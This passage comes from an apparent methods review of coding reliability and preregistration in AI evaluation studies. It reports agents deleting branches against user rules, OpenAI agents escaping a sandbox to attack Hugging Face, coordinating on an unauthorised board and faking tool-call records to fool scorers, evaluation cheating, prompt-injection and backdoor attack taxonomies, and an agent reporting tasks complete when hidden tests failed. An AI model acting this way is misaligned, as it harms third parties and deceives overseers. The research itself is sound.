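Readers can work this out because the authors say which documents were in the pilot. The version labels alone would have misled readers, since one coder's sheet has "1.6" next to all nine pilot documents. The authors identify this as a slip, and no calculation uses the label.

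Another change never received a version number. After coding had begun, one coder asked whether "acquired contamination" covered only internet access. The authors told both coders, in the same words, that it covered anything the model could reach outside its own weights, including files and search indexes. They logged this as a clarification because the codebook already said so, but it was in practice an amendment, since both coders then began using NA more often.

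After the reply, the coders still disagreed on acquired contamination in 18 documents, and in ten of these they disagreed about whether the variable applied. One coder used NA for several agents that plainly had access to files or software. The other refused to use it for a test without tools, although the manual's definition called for it. The authors have since replaced the prose definition with a series of checks, such as whether the test has a network connection, but nobody has yet tested the new rule.

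### Who settles disagreements

The coders disagreed on 98 of the 280 codes (8 for each of the 35 documents that both included). An author who had done no coding settled these disputes. Because this adjudicator knew the hypotheses, the registration imposed safeguards. The adjudicator could start only after the team had calculated and saved the agreement figures, and had to take the disputes in random order without seeing running totals. If a dispute could not be settled, the lower code would stand, but this never happened.

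The team also had to publish a breakdown of the adjudicator's decisions. In the 88 disputes where both coders had chosen a number rather than NA, the adjudicator chose the higher code in 50, the lower in 37 and a value in between in one. This split is fairly even, so there is no obvious sign of a preference for high or low disclosure rates.

The rates are imprecise despite the even split. The published 39% for subgroup results could have been from 14% to 51%, depending on how the adjudicator settled the disputes. For acquired contamination, the range is 0% to 45%. These ranges are more informative than a confidence interval alone because they show how much the result depends on one person's judgment.

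### One of three hypotheses held

The authors had registered three hypotheses about disclosure:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25% of documents in each group fully report the elicitation budget, and fewer than 25% fully report regeneration | Held, with a maximum of 21% for each |
| Documents address direct contamination far more often than the derivative, distributional and acquired types | Failed, at 5% against 0%, 8% and 5% |
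| System cards report the elicitation budget more often than benchmark papers do | Failed, at 0% against 21% |

The last result is in the opposite direction to the prediction. The difference is 21 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 42 that accounts for similarities between documents from the same company. Only four companies supplied the system cards, so the authors rely on the direction of the difference, not its exact size.

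The only prediction that held did so narrowly. Four of the 19 benchmark papers (21%) scored a 2 for elicitation, and a fifth would have brought the rate to 26%. Adjudication mattered here as well. A coder can give a 2 only after accepting the paper's description of the harness, and in 11 documents one coder accepted it and the other did not. The adjudicator gave all 11 a 1. That may be the right reading, but one more 2 among the benchmark papers would have overturned the prediction.

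### A missed threshold in *Frontier Lag*

An agreement threshold is useful only if missing it has consequences. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered a strict rule of this kind but did not follow it. Their audit, first posted in May and revised in September, measures how far academic evaluations of language models trail the best models available. They searched 112,303 records and used a language model to code the 18,574 papers they included. For each paper, they compared the main model tested with the strongest model available at the time, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

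This comparison depends on identifying each paper's main model, which is hard when a paper tests several. To check the coding scheme, the two authors independently coded a sample of 450 papers, and both judged 177 of them eligible. The plan required a kappa of at least 0.80 for factual fields, such as the main model, and 0.75 for fields that need more judgement. If any field fell short, they had to stop, revise the scheme and validate it again with two coders before the main extraction.

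For the main model, kappa was 0.681. The authors did not stop, because they had checked the threshold against a different figure, 0.896, which measured only whether the two coders agreed that a paper named a model at all. A program had also replaced both coders' choices with a single shared choice before that figure was calculated, so whenever both coders had named a model, they matched automatically, even if they had named different ones. These automatic matches account for 158 of the 177 papers.

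Gringras and Salahshoor later replaced human judgement with a mechanical rule that the registration had specified. Under this rule, a paper's main model is the tested model with the highest capability score. They applied the rule to lists of models that the language model had already extracted. They could not repeat the human validation, because each coder had recorded one model per paper instead of a full list.

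To see how much this mattered, they recalculated the gap using different choices of main model.

| Choice of main model | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Registered rule (highest score) | 10.45 |
| The language model's own choice | 12.63 |
| Listed model closest to the frontier | 10.45 |
| Listed model furthest from the frontier | 14.01 |

The direction of the result is the same under every choice. This was expected, since hardly any paper can test a model better than the best one available, and the authors call the test against a gap of zero nearly tautological. The size of the gap is less certain, mainly because most papers do not include their test dates, so the authors assumed a date 180 days before publication. Changing the assumed delay from zero to a full year moves the median gap from 14.84 to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that include a date and test a model with a score, the median gap is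 3.52. The unknown dates therefore affect the estimate more than the disputed choice of model does.

The accuracy of the coded field remains in doubt despite the checks. When different language models extracted the lists, the mechanical rule usually picked the same main model (kappa 0.88 to 0.91), so the procedure is repeatable, but two extractions can make the same mistake. The rule agreed less well with the human coders' adjudicated choices (kappa 0.627), partly because the humans had used a somewhat different definition. In 28 of 194 papers, the humans' choice was missing from the extracted list, so the range in the table does not cover those cases.

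The study missed two other thresholds. Three language models had to name exactly the same main model in at least 80% of papers, but did so in 79.2% (80 of 101). The plan required a halt here too, and again the authors carried on. For the type of task a paper tested, the human coders' kappa was 0.692 with 12 categories, below the minimum of 0.75. The authors then merged two pairs of categories, such as writing code and analysing code, and kappa rose to 0.755. Merging categories that coders confuse will usually raise agreement, so passing the threshold afterwards is weak evidence that the scheme works, though the merged categories may be sensible.

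The authors disclose all of this. A plan can prevent the original mistake by naming the exact column and script for each threshold and having the script block the next stage if the result is too low.

### A codebook frozen after the first pass

*Frontier Lag* set its threshold first and then failed to meet it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) fixed its codebook only after a first round of coding. It studies the safety frameworks in which AI developers promise to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities. Zhu asks how many of the important changes to a framework a reader could learn about from the developer's own announcement or changelog.

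Zhu codes changes as announced, partially announced or silent. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described a threshold for AI research ability as progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates". Zhu codes this change as partially announced because DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions, which points to the right part of the framework, but did not say it had removed the number.

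The study reports two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all important changes
- lenient rate = silent / all important changes

A Claude model did the first pass under version 0.1 of the codebook, producing 710 rows, one for each commitment traced from one version to the next or newly added. Version 0.1 had no code for partial announcements. Zhu added one in version 0.2, along with answers to six questions raised by the first pass, and froze that version the next day. The later stages therefore used a fixed codebook, but one informed by what Zhu had learned in the first pass.

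Zhu, who had designed the codebook and held the hypothesis, then adjudicated 244 of the 710 rows individually. These included every row the new rules affected and every important change the model had coded with low confidence. The adjudication changed 56 codes for how a change was announced, 46 of them from silent to partially announced.

The formulas do not support Zhu's claim that this drift ran against the strict finding. The strict rate counts both silent and partially announced changes, so moving a change from the first category to the second does not affect it. The 46 moves lower only the lenient rate, by about 12 percentage points. Another eight changes moved from announced to partially announced, which would raise the strict rate by about two points, so if anything the adjudication slightly favoured the strict finding.

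Zhu accepted the other 466 rows after checking 45 and changing one. Those rows still had codes from a version without the partial category. When the same model later coded all 710 rows three more times under version 0.2, it used that category far more widely than Zhu had. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any new run disagreed, had fresh copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers, and then reviewed the remaining conflicts.

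| Result | After the first adjudication | Final codes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient rate | 53% | 30% |
| Weakened commitments, strict rate | 75% | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments, strict rate | 50% | 52% |

The strict rate barely changed, but the lenient rate fell by more than two fifths. If Zhu had stopped after the first adjudication, Zhu would have reported that just over half of important changes went completely unmentioned, instead of three in ten.

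The contrast between weakened and strengthened commitments also depends on how the partial category is counted. Under the strict definition, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings (p = 0.022). Under the lenient definition, they failed to announce 33% and 30%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.74). Developers therefore seem more likely to be vague about weakenings than about strengthenings, but not much more likely to omit them altogether.

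Coders find this distinction difficult. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. On the 33 rows where all three announcement codes were possible, their agreement with Zhu, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.59 and 0.60. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The broad pattern held under both models' codes, but no second person coded anything. All the coding models came from Anthropic, and Anthropic's own framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the two rates.

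The study's list of documents is stronger than its coding. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks and stored a hash of each file where a copy was available. The hashes revealed nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. An audit that listed documents only by version number would have missed this change.

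### Disclosure and truth

Anyone with the documents can check what they disclose, but it is harder to establish whether outsiders can apply the coding rules. Only Angulo and colleagues tested this with coders who had not designed the study. Gringras and Salahshoor coded their own validation sample, and Zhu was the only human coder in *Silent Revision*. The outside coders' results were mixed but showed which rules need work, something a designer coding alone could easily have missed.

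None of these audits can establish whether a disclosure is true, or whether a missing one means nobody took the precaution. A company could have kept its test environment isolated without mentioning it. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any of Angulo and colleagues' eight variables for the evaluation the coders examined, but that may reflect a lack of space, since a system card often covers dozens of evaluations.

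A truthful statement can also give false reassurance. A document gets a 2, the highest code, for acquired contamination if it reports any one of four precautions, including a review of the transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a hacking evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Angulo and colleagues cite outside investigators who estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls the agents had deliberately faked. An evaluator could review such transcripts, miss the fakes and truthfully report the review, and the document would still get a 2.

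Zhu faces a similar limit with developers' accounts of their own revisions. Anthropic's compliance framework, a companion to its main safety policy, has a changelog for four versions, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Even a full set of versions would show only what a developer promised. Checking whether it ran the promised evaluations requires records of the tests, preferably including network logs that the agents could not alter.

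## Incident reports and agent transcripts coded after the fact

Researchers can list every system card that a company has published, but not every occasion on which an AI agent deleted the wrong files, because users report only some incidents. A census of incidents therefore covers only the reports that one search found. Those reports leave out details that researchers need, because people write them to get a fault fixed. Agents also keep failing in new ways, so a codebook based on last month's incidents may have no category for this month's.

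Before reading the reports, an analyst can still lock the search, the cut-off date, the inclusion rule and a code for missing information, but the categories are harder to settle that early.

### A field added after 15 episodes

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) studied cases in which a coding agent did something its user thought was ruled out. It used public bug reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, as they stood on 8 September 2026. In one report, a developer had written rules against deleting branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). The tool listed the rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch.

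A first search returned 137 reports. Yan read 16 that looked informative and included 13, which described 15 episodes. Yan did not record why those 16 stood out or any decision on the other 121. A broader search then returned 1,161 reports, including the original 16. A script ranked them and marked 608 as promising. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports and included 15, with one episode each. Only the second search has a usable census, because anyone with the ranked list could see which reports Yan read, rejected or never reached.

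Yan coded the first 15 episodes and then froze the codebook. One field recorded the type of gap between the protection the user relied on and what the software enforced. One type, "unclear enforcement", meant that a control worked as designed but the user could not see what it covered. During the second round, Yan found that this field did not show where in the agent a boundary had failed. Yan added a "failure stage" field with six values, such as the permission check and the recovery of saved work, recoded the first 15 episodes on that field only, and noted the change in an audit log.

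The added field does little to weaken the main result, which does not use it. Unclear enforcement accounts for 17 of the 30 episodes, and controls that broke account for 3. In the half of the paper's index before the freeze, the counts are 10 and 2. In the half after it, they are 7 and 1, so the same imbalance appears in the only half whose definitions existed before the coding. Fifteen hand-picked episodes cannot show how common either problem is, and Yan does not claim that they do.

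The results on failure stage are weaker because Yan derived the six stages from the coded episodes and already knew the gap type of each early episode when assigning its stage. All five failures at the recovery stage were cases of unclear enforcement, and broken controls appeared at only two of the six stages. These patterns are exploratory, and the study has no fresh episodes to test them on. The scheme for gap type was in effect fixed, while the one for failure stage was still open. A version table could record the status of each field, which would be more accurate than calling the whole codebook frozen.

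Further reading would probably have led to more changes. The last 15 episodes belonged to 13 technical families (groups of reports with the same underlying defect), none of which had appeared in the first round. The third batch of 30 reports produced five new families, compared with four in each of the first two. Yan stopped with 510 promising reports unread because reconstructing each case took so long.

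Where a report skipped a step, Yan coded it as unknown. Eleven of the 30 episodes have no documented recovery work, but recovery may still have been difficult. To guard against hindsight, Yan described each action alone and rated what it could have led to before coding the outcome. The deleted branch got a high rating because unsaved work could have been lost permanently, although a remote copy survived.

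The codebook also called for recoding about 20% of the episodes, or about six, after a delay to check whether the same person would give the same codes twice. Yan did not do this, and nobody else coded any episodes. The codebook and the audit log are available only on request, so most readers have to trust the account of the change.

### Deciding what counts as one item

The 30 episodes come from 28 bug reports and 24 technical families. The count of failures could be 30, 28 or 24, depending on whether the unit is a person's experience, a report or a defect.

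In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 papers, advisories and other sources on attacks against AI agents. Two coders independently listed the attacks and safeguards in these sources, and the two lists differed widely.

| | First coder | Second coder | Listed by both | Listed by at least one | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 280 | 251 | 164 | 367 | 284 |
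| Safeguards | 412 | 218 | 172 | 458 | 452 |

The coders then sorted the attacks into eight classes, such as prompt injection and memory poisoning. Of the 159 attacks that both coders had listed and classified, they gave the same class to 125 (78.62%, with a kappa of 0.75). These figures leave out attacks that only one coder listed. If those count as disagreements, the coders agreed on 125 of 367, or 34%.

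The lower figure is a poor measure of classification, since a coder cannot classify an attack that is not on their list. It better indicates what would happen if a second team started from the same 98 sources. Truong-Le and colleagues state that their figure leaves out disagreements about which records exist and when to split or merge them.

The coders had a rule that two attacks are separate if they work by a materially different mechanism or through a different attack surface, or if differences in access, delivery or activation make them different processes. A change of wording, target model or objective is not enough. Malicious instructions in a webpage and in an email can therefore be one attack, because both exploit the agent's failure to tell instructions from data. Two attacks delivered in the same file are separate if one relies on the agent following text and the other on running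 code. Words such as "materially" leave much to judgement, and the two lists suggest that the coders applied the rule differently.

The most common class of attack also depends on the unit counted. When attacks are counted, attacks on tools lead with 70 of the 284, ahead of prompt injection with 57. When papers are counted, prompt injection leads 38 to 21. A rule that counted webpages and emails separately could put prompt injection ahead on both measures. More data would not settle how to count attacks, just as it would not settle how to count the partial successes against models A and B.

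A resolver reconciled the two coders' lists by first deciding which records to keep, split or merge, and then assigning each record a class. In one case, a trigger hidden in a model took effect while the agent was using a tool. One coder called this a tool attack and the other a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor because the rules classify an attack by its cause, not by where the damage appears. The released data keep each coder's original record numbers and link them to the final list, so outsiders can trace these decisions.

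A lock on this kind of study should therefore include the rule for what counts as one item and, if possible, the finished list of items. Two people can divide the sources into items, settle their differences and freeze the list before anyone assigns a class. The team can then report agreement on the list separately from agreement on the codes. A shared list would not remove all disagreement, since even on matched safeguards the coders agreed only 41% of the time (kappa 0.37) on which part of the system a safeguard protects.

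### A revised manual applied to the same cases

Some coding rules that look clear can prove ambiguous when two coders apply them to a difficult case. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) includes a manual for classifying the parts and failures of systems that run many coding agents. For each failure, coders separately record where the error began, which control should have stopped it and what the fix changed. This prevents the circular result of coding every failure that a missing check could have caught as having started with the missing check.

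Hua froze version 1.0 on 3 November 2026, recorded its hash, and tested it on 46 published cases (26 software components and 20 incidents) that had not been used to write it. Two instances of the same family of language model coded the cases independently. They agreed on every component and, for each field, on 18 or 19 of the 20 incidents.

In much of this agreement, both coders judged that the record had too little information to decide. Across the 20 incidents and three fields, both chose an answer such as "undetermined" or "unknown" in 30 of the 60 pairs of codes. For the fix, both coders gave a definite answer for only six incidents. They agreed on all six, but six cases are a small basis for a kappa of 0.91. Hua reports the definite answers separately, and other incident studies would do well to copy this. The coders saw only short descriptions written by an AI agent, which Hua did not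 have checked for accuracy, so some of the missing facts may have been in the original sources.

The test also showed that two rules contradicted each other. In one incident, a model left something out, and a flaw in the surrounding software then hid the omission. One rule placed the origin at the earliest cause, which was the model, but the other treated a fix to the software as evidence that the software was the origin. Hua wrote version 1.1 to remove this and other conflicts, froze it the same day, and had two fresh model instances code the same 46 cases.

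| Field | Agreement under version 1.0 | Agreement under version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of each component | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Origin of the error | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Control that should have stopped it | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| What the fix changed | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Of the 86 comparisons, 20 changed. Four disagreements disappeared and nine new ones appeared, several of them about what counts as a fix. In the other seven, the coders had agreed before, but the code changed.

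Hua calls this second round a sensitivity check, not a validation, because the new rules came out of disagreements on these same cases. The round shows which codes depend on the wording of the rules, but it cannot show that version 1.1 works on other cases. A rise in agreement would have meant little for the same reason. The fall is harder to dismiss, but it amounts to one or two cases per field, and the coders changed along with the rules.

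For a planned study of failures in a real system, Hua proposes keeping undetermined cases in the denominator and reporting the result under both extreme assumptions. For example, if 6 of 20 incidents began in the infrastructure, 6 began elsewhere and 8 are undetermined, the infrastructure share is between 30% and 70%. Dropping the undetermined cases would give 50% and hide this uncertainty. The plan also counts repeated failures of the same test run within an hour as one incident.

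### Searching transcripts for cheating

Transcripts are more complete than incident reports, but there are often too many for people to read. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes how it uses other models to look for cheating. Cheating includes looking up a published answer instead of solving the task.

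The reviewing models work from a rubric, which is a codebook in the form of a prompt. Each benchmark has its own list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. The reviewers also receive the run's original score and the intended solution. For each suspected case, they give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages these confidence scores across several reviewers and counts a case as detected if the average is at least 5.

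The "other" category partly solves the problem of new kinds of failure, because a surprising case can be coded without changing the scheme. If "other" grows large, the team can divide it in a later version. The message numbers let a human check a code without rereading the whole transcript.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a rubric that the team refined while reading transcripts, rather than locking it beforehand. The team started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers and read the flagged passages by hand. Disagreements between reviewers showed which rules were unclear. This is a good way to find cheating, because missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm that someone can dismiss. It is less suited to comparing how often two models cheat, since the rubric may detect cheating better in the model whose transcripts shaped it. To compare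 models, a team could freeze the rubric and the cut-off once both had stabilised, then apply them to held-out transcripts. CAISI also stored its human reviewers' labels, and a team could hold some of these back to measure the frozen rubric's errors.

Whether an action is cheating also depends on what the agent was told. On one security benchmark, CAISI had forbidden agents from looking up additional information about a vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions explicitly allow that download. Clearer instructions also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. A census of stored runs should therefore record which instructions each agent received.

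The test conditions belong there as well. CAISI ran a coding benchmark with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was not clear about which setting was preferred, and CAISI discovered the difference only because the other evaluators had published their transcripts.

### A census limited by access

CAISI could read all its own transcripts, but outside investigators depend on what a developer gives them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise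 of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so the investigators could not tell whether the attack was part of a pattern.

The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR received the board's contents and, over three visits, a growing set of transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Unknown |
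| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | About 30% of activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Search for use of the message board, plus the earlier set | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

The 30% came from a simple check that other investigators could reuse. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of those to agents in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six of the 15, then repeated the check with a larger sample. METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August, while offering to continue without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose that option at first, but collected a fuller set after the second visit.

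On the final set, the same check traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. (The report's categories add up to 101, so one message may appear twice.) METR concludes that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but the sample alone is slightly less conclusive, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.6%.

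Both the check and the final search start from the board, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board would be missing from the transcripts, and the check would not detect the omission. METR found some communication outside the board and judged it a small minority.

The set produced by the first selection rule could not have been used to measure what share of agents joined the attack. One of the signs OpenAI searched for was any mention of Hugging Face, which favoured agents that had joined. The final set doesn't have this problem. In it, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part, or 58%. Among the 533 that had already been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Both figures are correct, but readers need the denominators to see why they differ.

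The choice of unit matters here too. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but 87% of them were pieces of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of parts to post. Reassembled, these pieces make up about 6,000 files. The board also held some 63,000 ordinary messages.

METR had its seven questions before the first visit but developed the coding categories during later visits. The model GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, eight defined during the second visit and four during the third. One of the late additions was tampering with transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed that agents were faking records of their own tool calls, which follow-up work then found. The new search led to at least 96 transcripts with faked calls, the source of the 7% that Angulo and colleagues cite. One of the seven questions was about concealment, but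 a codebook locked in July would probably have had no category for faked tool-call records.

The definitions also affected the results. In the final search, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though METR thinks the model applied the criteria too narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also covered some other ways of fooling the test's scorer.

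An AI agent drew up 56 categories of work for the messages, and another model assigned them. METR then found that the second model could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories. Merging them avoids false precision, but the published charts don't show how many of the messages were about tampering with transcripts.

Humans did little checking of these codes. METR did not have time to read much of the output from three of the twelve searches. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. Having another developer's model code at least a sample would have been a useful check. Outsiders cannot run this check because OpenAI limited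 the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

One part of the investigation was nearly locked in advance. On 13 August, METR sent OpenAI a written proposal for the data it would need to verify that the transcripts were complete. The search that produced the final set was similar to the one proposed, so the main rule for the census was written down two days before the investigators saw the search results. Future access agreements could include such a rule from the start, along with the random-message check and a minimum coverage below which the investigators would not report rates.

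## Registered experiments on AI agents and their security

METR's investigators had to devise categories for behaviour that had already happened. Experimenters can define their categories before running an experiment, and decide which results would count for or against a hypothesis. Three 2026 studies of AI agents in security settings did this. All three published their departures from the plan, and in each study part of what the researchers had locked turned out to be faulty.

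### A rules file tested on four coding agents

Many software teams put a short rules file in a code repository to tell coding agents what they may do. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Sandeep Dhuri asks whether such a file works as a security control or only as advice. Dhuri wrote a 278-word file with rules on matters such as money and passwords, and tested four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked under three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of almost the same length.

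The main tasks used 20 small repositories, but three of the agents have matched results for only 12. Before any run, Dhuri wrote 5 to 12 hidden tests for each repository and stored them where the agents could not read them.

Three of the agents were also tested on four security boundaries, each in five repositories. In the first, a service refused a request while a forbidden alternative stayed open. The others were a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. For the first three, a gate could stand between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was a filter with no AI in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

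Dhuri deposited the second version of the plan on 23 October 2026. The run began the next day and took about 14 hours.

### Verdicts from frozen code

The deposited files included a program that turns results into verdicts. For most hypotheses, it estimates a difference between two conditions with a 95% interval and applies four rules:

- **Supported:** the interval excludes zero in the predicted direction.
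- **Refuted:** the whole interval lies within a band of differences that the plan treats as too small to matter.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result, including a tie in every pair.
- **No verdict:** there are fewer than 20 observations.

Otterson's experiment on AI-written tests had only two possible outcomes, supported and not supported. Dhuri's scheme also distinguishes evidence that an effect is negligible from a lack of evidence.

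| | Prediction | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Fewer confirmed bugs with the rules file than with no file (main hypothesis) | Inconclusive | No confirmed bugs, so all 56 pairs tied |
| H2 | Fewer confirmed bugs with the rules file than with the neutral file | Not evaluated | Required support for H1 |
| H3 | The rules' effect fades between the first and third steps of a task | Inconclusive | 2.18 more flagged lines per 100 added (−0.08 to 4.96) |
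| H4 | Fewer requests to the forbidden route | No verdict | 15 runs per condition |
| H5 | Fewer destructive actions | No verdict | 15 runs per condition |
| H6 | Hidden-test score no more than five points lower with the rules file | Inconclusive | 7.7 points lower (2.6 to 13.4) |
| H7 | The rules file adds cost, but about as much as the neutral file does | Second part supported for Claude Code, no verdict for the others | About $0.03 more per task, too little to count as a difference |
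| H8 | Fewer agents follow the planted instruction | No verdict | 15 runs per condition |
| H9 | Fewer agents add the planted package | No verdict | 15 runs per condition |

Readers need the numbers to interpret the labels. For H6, every value in the interval is a loss, so the rules file did lower the average score. The verdict is still "inconclusive" because the hypothesis allowed a loss of up to five points, and the interval includes losses both smaller and larger than that.

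Whether H3 counted as supported depended on how the interval was computed. The registered method resamples whole repositories and gives an interval that just includes zero. A simpler method that resamples individual pairs gives an interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which would have counted as support. Without the registration, an author could have chosen between the methods after seeing both results.

### One agent's reading of the rules

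Almost all of the loss came from Codex CLI, which passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file, 67.7% with the rules file and 100% with the neutral file. The pass rates of the other three agents each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

One rule in the file required a key for any operation a caller might retry, so that repeating the request would have no second effect. Another limited agents to exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required the key even where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent it. In 11 of its 36 steps, the agent reported the task complete when its own tests passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Those 11 steps come from only four repositories, because later steps inherited the requirement added in the first.

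Dhuri had not planned this conflict between the rules and accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. Freezing the tests prevented Dhuri from adjusting them after seeing the scores, but it also fixed Dhuri's reading of an ambiguous file as the correct one. The fall to 67.7% therefore shows how far Codex CLI's reading differed from Dhuri's, but does not show that it wrote worse code.

The result also came from a different model than the one in the plan. Dhuri had registered gpt-5.6-sol but started Codex CLI without specifying a model, so it used its default, gpt-6.1-sol. Session files later revealed the substitution. Vaccaro's template requires exact model identifiers, but listing one in the plan does not ensure that the software runs that model.

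### How the boundary question became untestable

Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions twice at the three service boundaries, once without the gate and once with it. The runs without the gate would have shown how often agents crossed a boundary when nothing stopped them, but the run script left those runs out.

| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | Registered crossings |
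|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45, all blocked | 0 of 45 |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45, all blocked | 0 of 45 |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The registered count of crossings came from the simulated service's log. Blocked requests never reach that log, so the two zeros in the last column were certain before the run began.

The gate's log records attempts in 5 of 90 steps, but these are a poor substitute. All five came from OpenCode, as did six of the seven requests under the neutral file. A blocked agent received a message naming the gate, which could change what it did next, and one agent tried seven times. The gate also removed the planted instruction from one repository's material, so the agents there had nothing to follow. The fourth boundary, the planted package, had no gate. No agent added the package in the 30 runs with no file or the rules file, and one did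 in the 15 runs with the neutral file.

One secondary measure did change with the rules file. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without a file. In its five runs with the rules file, no found token reached the service, but the gate blocked one attempt to use one, so five to one may be a fairer comparison than five to none. An exact test gives p = 0.008 for five to none and p = 0.048 for five to one. Because this was one of about a dozen secondary measures, even the smaller p-value is weak evidence, and Dhuri treats the result as a lead for the next study.

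Several checks failed to catch the script error. Dhuri's working instructions of 18 October included both sets of runs. The script of 21 October omitted one set, yet Dhuri logged it as matching the registration on 21, 22 and 23 October. Dhuri found the mistake while reading the gate's logs on 12 November, a day after the frozen code had produced its verdicts.

The registration described the gate as an additional condition and named the gap between ungated agents and the gate as the study's contribution, so anyone comparing it with the data can see that half of the comparison is missing. Without the registration, an author could have presented the gated runs as the intended design and truthfully reported that no agent had crossed a boundary in 90 runs, even though that result reflected the gate rather than the agents' behavior.

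The frozen code could not detect the problem. It returned "no verdict" only because the sample was too small, and in a larger study it could have produced a false conclusion. With 35 runs per condition and no crossings in either, the interval for the difference would be about −9.9 to 9.9 percentage points. That falls within the registered band of ten points either way, so the code would have returned "refuted", meaning that the file makes no important difference at a boundary.

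The first registration planned 25 runs per condition at each boundary. The second planned 20, the minimum for a verdict, but Dhuri's prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out, leaving 15. All three numbers were below the 35 needed for "refuted". At 20 runs, the interval formula Dhuri used would have required at least five crossings without the file and none with it for "supported". The agents crossed so rarely that even a faultless experiment would probably have been inconclusive.

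### A security agent with and without its verifier

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) studied an agent that tests a web application for weaknesses and reports them. In the full system, a second model checks each proposed finding against the evidence, and ordinary code carries out that model's decision. The experiment compared 10 runs that included this verification stage with 10 that did not, all on a training application with deliberate flaws.

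The plan grew out of a failed pilot that compared five versions of the system, with three runs each. The scores separated completely in only one pair of versions, where every run of the full system scored above every run without the verifier. This apparent effect could have been chance. Two groups of three runs that do not really differ will still separate completely one time in ten, and five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such separation. Moutesidis had also tuned the grading program on the same findings it graded.

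For the new experiment, Moutesidis fixed the random order of the runs, the outcome measures and the tests before the first run. Runs could be excluded only for infrastructure failures, and none were.

| Outcome | With verifier | Without verifier | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings removed before the report (median) | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Reported findings judged to be true (median) | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
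| Known flaws found (median) | 25% | 20% | 0.158 |
| Findings reported (median) | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Findings reported with too low a severity (total) | 17 | 15 | 0.854 |

The first row has the smallest p-value but is the least informative outcome. The verifier stage exists to remove findings, and little else in the system can remove them, so this row mainly confirms that switching the stage on and off worked. The second row is a better test of whether the stage improves reports. The model that made the judgements did not know which runs had used the verifier, but it belonged to the same family as the agent. The registered human check has not yet taken place, and Moutesidis treats the result as provisional.

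### Six departures and a changed prompt

Moutesidis lists six departures from the plan.

| Departure | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| A masking routine missed one format, so the training application's login data entered the evidence files | Both groups |
| The locked software version introduced a new round of checks late in each run | Both groups equally |
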